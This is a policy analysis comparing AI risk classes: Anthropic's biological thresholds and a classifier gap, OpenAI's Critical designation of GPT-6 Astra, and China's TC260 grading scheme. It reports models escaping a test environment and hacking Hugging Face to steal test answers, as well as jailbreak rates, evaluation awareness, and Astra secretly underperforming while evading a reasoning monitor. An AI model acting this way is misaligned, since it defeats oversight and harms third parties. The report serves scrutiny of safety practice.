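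The reviewers' most serious concern was that no independent party appeared to have checked Anthropic's judgment. Anthropic had let METR, an outside evaluator, test the model for risks from automated AI research, but disclosed no comparable assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers wanted a third party to see the unpublished evidence and state its own conclusion. They had not seen that evidence themselves, so their agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence than such an assessment would be.

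SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* similarly argues that the field as a whole has few processes for making these decisions deliberately, and that biological ability is harder to observe and measure than hacking skill. SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation that helped develop some of Anthropic's tests.

### Warning levels below the threshold

CB-2 describes the end of a long process, and no responsible developer would test that process by making a weapon. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, argues that this favours the lower severity class. An assessor needs evidence about nearly every step from design to deployment to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but only one missing or doubtful step to argue that it has not.

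The proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 and add warning levels between them. Each level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how much time a model saves in a trial or how much human correction its work needs. The developer would decide beforehand which results trigger which safeguards. Partial evidence would then move a model up unless the developer could justify leaving it where it was.

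Suppose Anthropic had set a warning level at a tenfold saving of time on expert work. The pairs in the June crop exercise took two days to do work that graders estimated would take 40 to 95 days, which is 20 to almost 50 times faster. Mythos 5 would have easily exceeded the warning level, although this comparison relies on the graders' estimate because nobody had timed a team without AI.

Google DeepMind already does something similar, setting alert thresholds below the critical levels in its safety framework so that it can start preparing before a model reaches a critical level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and that the company was speeding up work on safeguards.

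Anthropic's system cards define "benchmarks of notable capability" for the automated tests, such as beating three-quarters of the human participants. Mythos 5 passed several of these benchmarks, but passing one does not trigger any particular safeguard.

Warning levels would make decisions near the threshold easier for outsiders to follow, but they would probably need frequent revision as new models exceeded them. A developer could also reword a warning level as easily as Anthropic reworded CB-2, unless someone else had to approve the change.

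### What the lower class changed in practice

Mythos 5's lower class did not lead to lighter protection. Anthropic was worried enough to add new classifiers (screening models) to Fable 5 that cover advanced biology research as well as obvious weapons questions. When they detect such a request in Anthropic's apps, an older, less capable model answers it. Researchers with legitimate projects can apply for access to the full model. Anthropic kept these wider restrictions for Fable 5.1.

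This is largely what Anthropic had promised to do for a CB-2 model. A formal CB-2 classification would have added the work on threat routes and policy advice, but it would not have stopped the release, because the company no longer promises to pause when its safeguards fall short.

Classifying Mythos 5 as CB-2 would have made a weakness in its security harder to overlook. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect the weights of CB-2 models against well-resourced attackers, roughly to the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Its Risk Reports must discuss whether the company has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standard. Anthropic would probably not have met that standard for Mythos 5. It kept its ASL-3 security and admitted that a capable state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting at the model's unprotected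 biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were making this a priority.

Anthropic gained little commercially from the lower class, since it accepted most of the cost of the higher one. But it avoided having to measure itself against a standard it probably could not meet, and it kept its freedom to decide which models get the wider restrictions and for how long. For example, Anthropic did not apply them to Claude Opus 5, because it considered that model weaker. Yet Opus 5 had been the company's best model before Mythos 5.1 on one of the two automated tests for novel weapons. The decision may have been right, but no published rule determined it.

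### Eleven months without the filters

For known weapons, Anthropic's argument that the remaining risk was low depended heavily on classifiers that block dangerous conversations. In August 2026, it disclosed that these classifiers had not covered any traffic on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026.

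About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they exchanged about 133 million messages and answers with the models, according to The Next Web. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the amateurs CB-1 covers. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

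The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer would have seen a dangerous conversation afterwards. The two layers of defence were not independent, because a single mistake disabled both.

Anthropic then used another of its models to search the old conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test conversations. They found a few that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The evidence for this is fairly good, though it assumes that the model used for the search didn't miss anything important.

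Testing the classifiers more thoroughly would not have revealed the problem. Let c be the share of traffic that the classifiers cover, and e the share of harmful requests they block where they do run. If harmful requests are spread evenly, the share that gets through is

1 − c × e.

As an invented example, if e is 99% and coverage (c) is complete, 1% gets through. If coverage falls to 95%, almost 6% does. Anthropic had put great effort into measuring e but had assumed that coverage was complete. Even this formula understates the risk from a determined attacker, who would look for the uncovered route and meet no filter there.

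The gap affected the residual estimate but not the inherent class, so Anthropic could correct its estimate without reclassifying any model. It corrected its Risk Report of February 2026, in which it had not considered the contractor platforms, and now rates the risk from known weapons at that time as "low" rather than the "very low" it originally published. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Boeing made a comparable error in counting on its pilots, but it had built that assumption into the class itself.

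Anthropic said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Mowshowitz thought this was the right thing to worry about, and was struck by how long such mistakes last and how many conversations they affect. Anthropic had already found another problem on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip led it to a few contractors who had obtained unauthorised access to its models. This included about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic closed that route on the day it confirmed the tip.

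Anthropic found and published the classifier gap itself, apparently without prompting from any law or regulator. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has had the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report. It did not request one for the August report.

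## GPT-6 Astra: the first model OpenAI put in its top class

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, its highest class. It released the model to the public on 3 September. Less than three months before the announcement, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 fell short of Anthropic's upper weapons threshold.

Those two dates look contradictory if "Critical" means too dangerous to release. OpenAI's original rules came fairly close to that meaning, but the company rewrote them in 2025.

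### Four levels, scored twice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. For each risk, staff would run the same tests on a version of the model without safeguards, which might have extra training to bring out the dangerous ability, and on a version with its safeguards in place. The first score was therefore an inherent class and the second a residual class.

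A model's score before safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect it against theft. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was High or below. OpenAI (2025) repeated both limits in an update on its voluntary commitments that February.

A model that scored Critical before safeguards could still eventually reach the public. OpenAI gave an example in which staff forecast that a model would reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company would stop training the model until safeguards could hold the score after safeguards at High, and would ask a qualified outside auditor, if it could find one, to confirm the result. To release the model, OpenAI would have to lower that score by one more level, and limiting access to trusted users could count towards that.

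The second score was a weak measure of hacking ability, because a model that has learned to refuse will do badly on a hacking test even if it has the skills to pass. The low score shows that the refusals worked on that test, but an attacker may find a wording that gets around them and then be able to use the model's full ability.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI dropped the second score in April 2025. The change log of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no part in its work, and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. High and Critical now describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied.

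OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates a model High if the model significantly increases the risk of such harm by existing means, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of such harm by unprecedented means.

| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| What the class describes | Risk, before and after safeguards | Capability, before safeguards |
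| Condition for release | A score of Medium or below after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | A score of High or below after safeguards | For a Critical model, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which must then protect development too |
| Software a Critical model can break into | "All software projects" | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" |

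A filter can no longer lower a model's class from Critical to High, which fixes a problem the old version shared with Boeing's classification of MCAS.

But OpenAI also dropped its scale for rating the risk that remains after safeguards. Under the 2023 version, an outsider could ask whether a released model had scored Medium or below on that scale. Now an outsider can ask only whether the safeguards are sufficient, with no level to compare them with. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can act without the group, although the board can reverse the decision.

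The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, regretted losing the lower levels because they had helped him think about how dangerous different models were. He took the top of the old scale to mean that a developer should not train the model further, and should ideally go back to an earlier version. OpenAI kept part of this in 2025, when it promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model, but only until it had specified suitable safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified them. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

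### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the lower class, High, required. OpenAI had just released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) makes a more cautious claim. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity benchmarks, which the company considered necessary but not sufficient for a High classification. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards. Anthropic had taken a similar approach with Claude Opus 4.

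The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out some of those safeguards. The framework lists safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for models that are High in cybersecurity and that the company uses internally on a large scale. Midas argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore also a new California law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

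Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company said these safeguards were needed only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

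The framework's wording gives OpenAI some support, though probably not enough. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the entry for High cybersecurity, but in the column that explains the risk. The column that lists the safeguards has no such condition. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI names a lack of autonomous ability as one way to show that a misaligned model could not do severe harm. On that reading, the requirement still applied, and OpenAI could have met it by demonstrating that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. In OpenAI's favour, the 2025 commentary was also tentative about this entry, describing High as "probably" triggering misalignment safeguards.

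It was also uncertain whether the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts. Midas pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI therefore applied opposite defaults to the same model, moving it into the higher class because of doubt about its hacking ability but not adding the extra safeguards for doubt about its autonomy, which would have applied to OpenAI's own internal work.

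OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company write its own plan and change it as needed.

### A break-in before the classification

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke out of a closed environment during a test of hacking ability. They reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

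*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several people who thought this looked like Critical ability and should have triggered the promised halt. Johnston agreed on a plain reading but saw room for dispute, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the flaws the models used may not have included the most severe kind. He added that the models had apparently worked alone for days, so OpenAI could no longer rely on the argument it had made about autonomy in February.

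OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the class. In August it said it had assessed Sol as High. In September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it had evidently not designated the unreleased model Critical either. It also said Astra was not involved in the break-in.

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products, which it had switched off for the test, would have prevented the incident. This may well be right, but it concerns only the residual risk. Since 2025 the class has described what a model can do without safeguards, and a test with the safeguards off is good evidence of that. A better argument for High would be that Hugging Face's systems may not have been "hardened" in the definition's sense, a term OpenAI has not defined precisely.

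### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

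The firm designation followed 25 days later in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- It can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, without human help. (An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw. A hardened system has extra defences against attack.)
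- It can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish when somebody gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI's summary of what Astra can do closely follows the wording about unknown flaws in many systems.

It is unclear whether OpenAI halted development as it had promised. It stopped some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks, but did so in response to the Hugging Face break-in. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

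The promise also allowed development to resume as soon as OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The September announcement contains something like that standard. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without permission. In the announcement, OpenAI did not give a threshold for meeting either requirement.

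### What the tests found

Most of the figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last three tests in this table.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing 262 compiled programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software modelled on parts of OpenAI's own systems, 22 targets | 1 | 10 |
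| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, 226 challenges | 34 | 86 |
| The seven "Elite" challenges | 0 | 0 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once, out of 10 | 6 | 9 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that asks a model to turn 41 known browser-engine flaws into exploits. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because Astra's training data included old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different public flaw it had memorized. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

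The strongest evidence comes from longer trials on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools. They supervised it for safety, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections and run code on the host computer. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some normal defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In an operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

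Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that let a person without a login read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

These results leave some doubt about whether Astra meets the definition's requirement of "many". OpenAI described successful trials on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, and the outside tester's results did not extend to its hardest targets. OpenAI could have made a reasonable case for the lower class, and Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 under similar uncertainty. OpenAI chose the higher class, having already accepted some delay and expense because Astra might belong there.

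### Weights, product or access tier

Most people who use Astra can't get the hacking ability that put it in the top class. OpenAI noted that its benchmark results reflect Daybreak Blue, an access tier for vetted people and organisations that do defensive security work, and not the default product. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue users later.

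In the system card, OpenAI shows how much the tier matters by comparing how often each model completed security tasks with the default safeguards and with Daybreak Blue access.

| Task | Sol, default | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test a system's defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

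Astra would look slightly less dangerous than Sol, a model in the class below, if judged by its default product, but it is clearly more capable than Sol for Daybreak Blue users. Even for them, it fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of all kinds of cyber tasks.

OpenAI assigns the class to the model itself, in practice the weights. That seems right for deciding how to protect the model, because product safeguards don't stop a thief who copies the weights, and a model can misbehave during training, before there is a product. The framework therefore calls for testers to use a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI applies the same logic to the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it classed as High and released later in September with the previous generation's safeguards.

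The decision to release, though, should depend on who can do what through each tier. An outsider would learn more if the default product, Daybreak Blue and OpenAI's own staff access each had a separate residual class, because one label can't convey the different protections involved. The default tier is open to almost anyone but blocks most exploit work. Daybreak Blue allows that work, so it depends on good vetting and on attackers not hijacking a vetted person's account. Individuals have to turn on extra account security before they can use it.

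Even within a tier, protection depends on how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI's added monitor looks for signs that Astra is acting outside the user's instructions and can pause its work. For some requests from other companies' software, the monitor can raise an alert but can't link the requests together or stop them automatically. OpenAI also keeps building on the same weights, and on 29 September it added a section to the system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Such agents have more opportunities to do damage than a chatbot, but the weights have the same class in both uses.

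### The safeguards, and who checked them

OpenAI planned for two dangers: that attackers would misuse Astra, and that Astra would do something harmful that nobody had asked for.

Its main figure on misuse is the refusal rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, and Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because OpenAI had chosen prompts designed to defeat earlier models, but half of them came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training.

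A rate of 91.5% would be weak protection on its own. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of n jailbreaks succeeds would be

1 − 0.915ⁿ,

which is nearly 60% after ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone. Other models screen conversations and block dangerous answers, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that keep trying. It had four private companies attack the whole system, with feedback on which layer had stopped them. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which require both that the trick works against the policy and that the model keeps its skill. OpenAI's own automated attacks did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added countermeasures.

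OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions with a scenario based on the Hugging Face break-in. It gave the models very hard hacking problems and left a tempting shortcut in the surrounding test system. Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that this result, from one kind of trap, doesn't establish how Astra behaves in other situations. In another test, Astra tried to get around access restrictions and similar barriers 19% of the time, compared with 64% for Sol. Astra may have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. In simulated internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in about 9% of tasks, compared with under 3% for Sol.

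As a safeguard, OpenAI monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor reading only their reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. In the same experiment with a coding test, the monitor caught none of Astra's cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

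OpenAI found that Astra could hide its ability when told to underperform, which makes its low scores less convincing. This matters more for Astra's other classes than for its cybersecurity class, which is already the highest. OpenAI put Astra at High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, partly because it scored under the relevant thresholds. The finding doesn't show that Astra hides its ability without being told to, but the lower classes now depend on the assumption that it didn't do so in those tests, which OpenAI would struggle to check.

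Besides Irregular and the four private companies, outside testers included SecureBio, which tested Astra's biological abilities and safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute, which studied how easily Astra could evade monitoring. The institute had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and made no claim about whether monitoring would work overall. OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and its leadership made the decision, using an internal report that the system card only summarizes.

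### Whether a top class should stop a release

The best defence of what OpenAI did is a comparison with aviation. Every airliner has failure conditions in the catastrophic class, but airlines still fly these planes because the class determines how much protection the manufacturer must build in. Critical worked in a similar way, leading OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development, improve its security, restrict the most dangerous functions and pay for a good deal of extra monitoring. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company acknowledged that the limits would also hinder some businesses and agencies trying to fix their own systems.

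If a Critical rating had banned release, OpenAI would have had a strong reason never to assign it. Holden Karnofsky described the same pressure at Anthropic. A class that allows release under strict conditions is easier to assign honestly, and OpenAI assigned it on evidence that it could have argued either way.

The two days between designation and release understate how long OpenAI had been preparing. It had begun strengthening Astra's safeguards by 7 August, almost four weeks before the release. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to start that work once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. The August announcement, rather than the designation, therefore changed how OpenAI handled the model. By the time of the designation, the safeguards were nearly ready and little work remained that could delay the release.

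Unlike aviation's top class, however, OpenAI's has no fixed test that a product can fail. An aircraft manufacturer with a catastrophic failure condition must meet a fixed probability target and show that no single failure can cause the condition. OpenAI did not say beforehand which result would have kept Astra off the market. Under its 2023 rules, a score above Medium after safeguards would have prevented release. OpenAI was right that the score was a poor measurement, but it replaced the score with a judgment that outsiders can't check, made by its own leaders, who have an obvious commercial interest in the result.

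A top class does not always have to stop releases, but the objection that it must is partly right, because some part of the scheme has to be able to stop one. If the class no longer does, the test of the safeguards must. OpenAI already had material for such a test, and could have announced in August that it would hold Astra back for as long as any outside team could find a jailbreak that met its severity criteria. The system card instead describes a process for fixing jailbreaks quickly.

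The gap will matter more for Astra's successors, because OpenAI has no class above Critical. A model that could break into ten times as many hardened systems as Astra would get the same label. Boeing's analysis of its angle-of-attack sensors had the same defect.

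## China's grading principles: class by setting, capability and scale of use

China's AI Safety Governance Framework grades uses of AI, so the same model can be assigned a low level in an office and a high one in a power station. OpenAI, by contrast, gives GPT-6 Astra one class wherever the model runs.

The framework comes from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, called China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) names three factors for grading a risk:

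- the application scenario, meaning where people use the system and for what
- the level of intelligence, roughly how capable the system is and how much it does on its own
- the scale of application, such as the number of people who depend on it

The list is open-ended because in Chinese it ends with a character that means "and so on". Whoever does the grading then chooses countermeasures to match the level.

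### How the levels developed

The 2024 version contained only the idea of grading AI systems. TC260 began grading risks in version 2.0, in September 2025, using the same three factors, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies. SESEC translates the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

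Version 3.0 keeps the same factors. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, describes it as putting more emphasis than before on grading and on matching measures to the level of risk. The larger change concerns AI agents. TC260 now lists the risks of agents and of robots under their own headings, and its appendix on managing agents is about three times as long as the one on grading. TC260 explains that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. This shift makes the intelligence factor harder to grade, because a model's answers in a test show only part of what it might do with access to other software.

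In July 2026 TC260 published a more detailed method as a draft national standard for grading AI applications, which China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, has summarised. An assessor first identifies the types of risk from the scenario, the task (generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously) and the system's capability and autonomy. The assessor then grades the risk by its probability and the severity of its effects, again on five levels. The overall level follows the "highest and strictest" principle.

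Scale is not among the draft's three starting points, though it could still enter through severity, because a fault that reaches more people does more harm. The draft also counts probability, so its levels are levels of risk and not pure severity classes. If p and s are the probability and severity of one risk, and g is the rule that turns them into a level, the natural reading of the draft is

overall level = max g(p, s), over all the risks identified.

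The assessor weighs probability and severity together within each risk, then takes the maximum across risks.

### Who grades, and what a level triggers

Developers and operators of AI applications would do the grading under the draft standard. Regulators could hardly do it all themselves, because China had more than 5,300 AI companies in 2025 and over 700 registered generative models by the end of that year. An official at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, told CNR that the approach combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Another official conceded that some of the evidence is still missing, because China lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for back doors in open-source components, and for how well safeguards work.

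Version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, as Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). So no level can, by itself, legally stop a release. The principle is only that a higher level calls for stronger measures. TC260's first version was more specific about consequences. LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* describes its proposal that developers register any system whose computing and reasoning capacity passes a threshold, or that works in certain industries.

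The levels may still become important. China Briefing notes that Chinese regulators often use recommended standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding laws, and the personal information law alone allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of a year's turnover. China Briefing also suggests that the higher levels could later bring heavier filing, assessment or licensing duties.

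That gives companies a reason to want a low level. China Briefing advises them to plan the product, the extent of its deployment and the human oversight around a "target tier", since lowering the level of a live application costs far more. If adding human oversight lowers the level, the level is partly a residual class. A company may make its product safer by narrowing what it can do, but it may also just describe the setting in milder terms, which changes only the paperwork. At first, only the company can tell the difference.

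The "highest and strictest" principle helps when two levels both seem to apply, but by itself it does not settle what a company should do when it can't establish how probable a risk is. A company that grades itself could treat that uncertainty as a reason to choose either a higher or a lower level.

### One model as a writing aid, a triage assistant and a grid controller

Suppose three organisations build products on the same general-purpose model. The grades below are invented and run from 1 (low) to 5 (extremely serious). The last two columns combine them in different ways.

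| Product | Scenario | Intelligence | Scale | Highest factor | Average, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing aid with 20 million users, who edit each draft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3, considerable | 2, moderate |
| Triage assistant that suggests which emergency patients a nurse in one hospital should see first | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4, major | 2, moderate |
| Agent that switches power lines for 5 million people without asking anyone | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5, extremely serious | 4, major |

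If the highest-rated factor determines the overall level, moving the model from the writing aid to the hospital raises the level from considerable to major. The scenario alone accounts for the change, since the model is no more capable, still only produces text for a person to act on, and serves far fewer people. The hospital scenario rates higher because a bad ranking can leave a patient with a heart attack in the waiting room, whereas a bad sentence wastes a minute of a writer's time.

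The grid agent differs from the triage assistant on all three factors. Its scenario grade alone puts it at the top level, so its autonomy and scale don't change its level. Scale sets the writing aid's level. If 500 people in one office used it, its scale grade would fall to 1 and its level to moderate.

The main advantage of grading by setting is that the same model can receive different classes in different settings. A capability test would have given the same result in all three settings, because the model is the same in each. An assessor can also look at the hospital itself, whereas the EU relies on the provider's stated purpose.

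The three factors also need different kinds of evidence. An operator can count users fairly easily, but only after launch. A level assigned before then depends on a forecast, and the operator has to revisit it as the product spreads. Assessing the scenario requires someone who knows the workplace. A model developer may not know whether nurses check the suggested order or just follow it when the ward is full, and the hospital may not know either until somebody watches them work. Assessing the intelligence factor requires tests of the model, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

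### Taking the highest factor or weighing them together

Averaging gives the triage assistant and the writing aid the same level, which is wrong because the hospital's small size offsets the danger to its patients. Different weights would separate the two products, but a company that grades itself could choose weights that suit it.

Taking the highest factor avoids that trade-off and is easy to check, but it discards a lot of information. If 1,000 hospitals adopted the triage assistant and its scale grade rose from 1 to 3, it would still be major, even though far more patients would depend on it. If the power company made an engineer approve each switch and the grid agent's intelligence grade fell from 4 to 2, the agent would still be extremely serious. With averaging, the triage assistant would move up to considerable and the grid agent would move down to the same level.

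A rule that takes the maximum also drifts upward as assessors add factors, just as it did with a growing list of uses. Suppose a scheme has four factors, and each puts a fifth of all systems in the top class. If the factors are independent, the share of systems in the top class is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

The share could range from 20%, if the four factors always applied to the same systems, to 80%, if they never overlapped. In practice the factors are correlated, since capable models tend to get more autonomy, so the true share would probably be below 59%.

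Toh and Jain use the maximum in their proposal for tiered access to AI. They grade a system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of errors in its domain, and a combined measure of its declared use and demonstrated safety. The tier determines who may use the system and on what terms:

| Tier | Typical use | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI for Learning | Teaching and AI literacy | Anyone, anonymously if they like | Open |
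| 2, AI for Exploration | Research, development, ordinary business | Registration and identity checks that tighten with capability | Open or restricted |
| 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable or consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full records | Not available for download |

The autonomy factor, which has five steps, shows this drift. At step 0 a system only answers prompts. At step 3 it works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world. From step 3 up, autonomy counts towards placing a system in Tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2. A system that its developer offers for autonomous operation goes into Tier 3 in any case. An agent that books someone's travel and pays their bills might well qualify, and it would then share a tier with systems for defence and aviation. TC260 observes that personal assistants and phones with built-in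 agents are moving quickly from specialist use to the general public. Under Toh and Jain's rule, many of these products would fall into Tier 3, which is meant for vetted organisations, even though millions of people want them on their phones.

They could correctly reply that autonomy multiplies the harm from a mistake, but an agent that runs errands and a frontier model with dangerous knowledge of biology need different controls. The agent mostly needs spending limits and a way to undo its actions. Vetting its owner would do little to prevent a wrong booking.

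Ratings under the draft Chinese standard should drift upward more slowly, because an assessor can give a low level to a severe but very improbable harm before taking the maximum. The standard's appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. Ratings can still drift as that list grows, because an application has more chances to score highly on at least one risk.

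### When nobody controls the setting

A nurse could paste a list of patients into the writing aid and ask who should be seen first. The product would then be doing triage, but it would still have the level its provider assigned to it as a writing aid. A provider that runs the model on its own servers could notice this pattern of use by checking its records, and then reassess the level.

A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't have those records. TC260 recognises in its list of risks that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer can't send a fix to every copy. (It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safety rules.) According to the state television interview reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), version 3.0 also draws red lines for people who download and use open models. These prohibitions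 may deter companies that regulators can inspect, but they will do less to deter anonymous users abroad.

A developer's own tests lose much of their value in the same way. Toh and Jain stress that an evaluation covers one model, while other people then retrain it, merge it with other models or build it into agents, and share the results. These derivatives may have abilities or settings that the evaluators never considered.

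Grading by setting works worst for deliberate attacks. TC260 warns that AI lets people carry out complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, but no operator will declare a cyberattack as an application scenario. Capability is the useful factor for this hazard, and it has to count even when the declared setting is harmless. Basing the class on the highest of the three factors ensures this. Averaging them would let a mild setting and a small number of users offset a dangerous capability, which is hard to defend once anyone can copy the model and use it in another setting.

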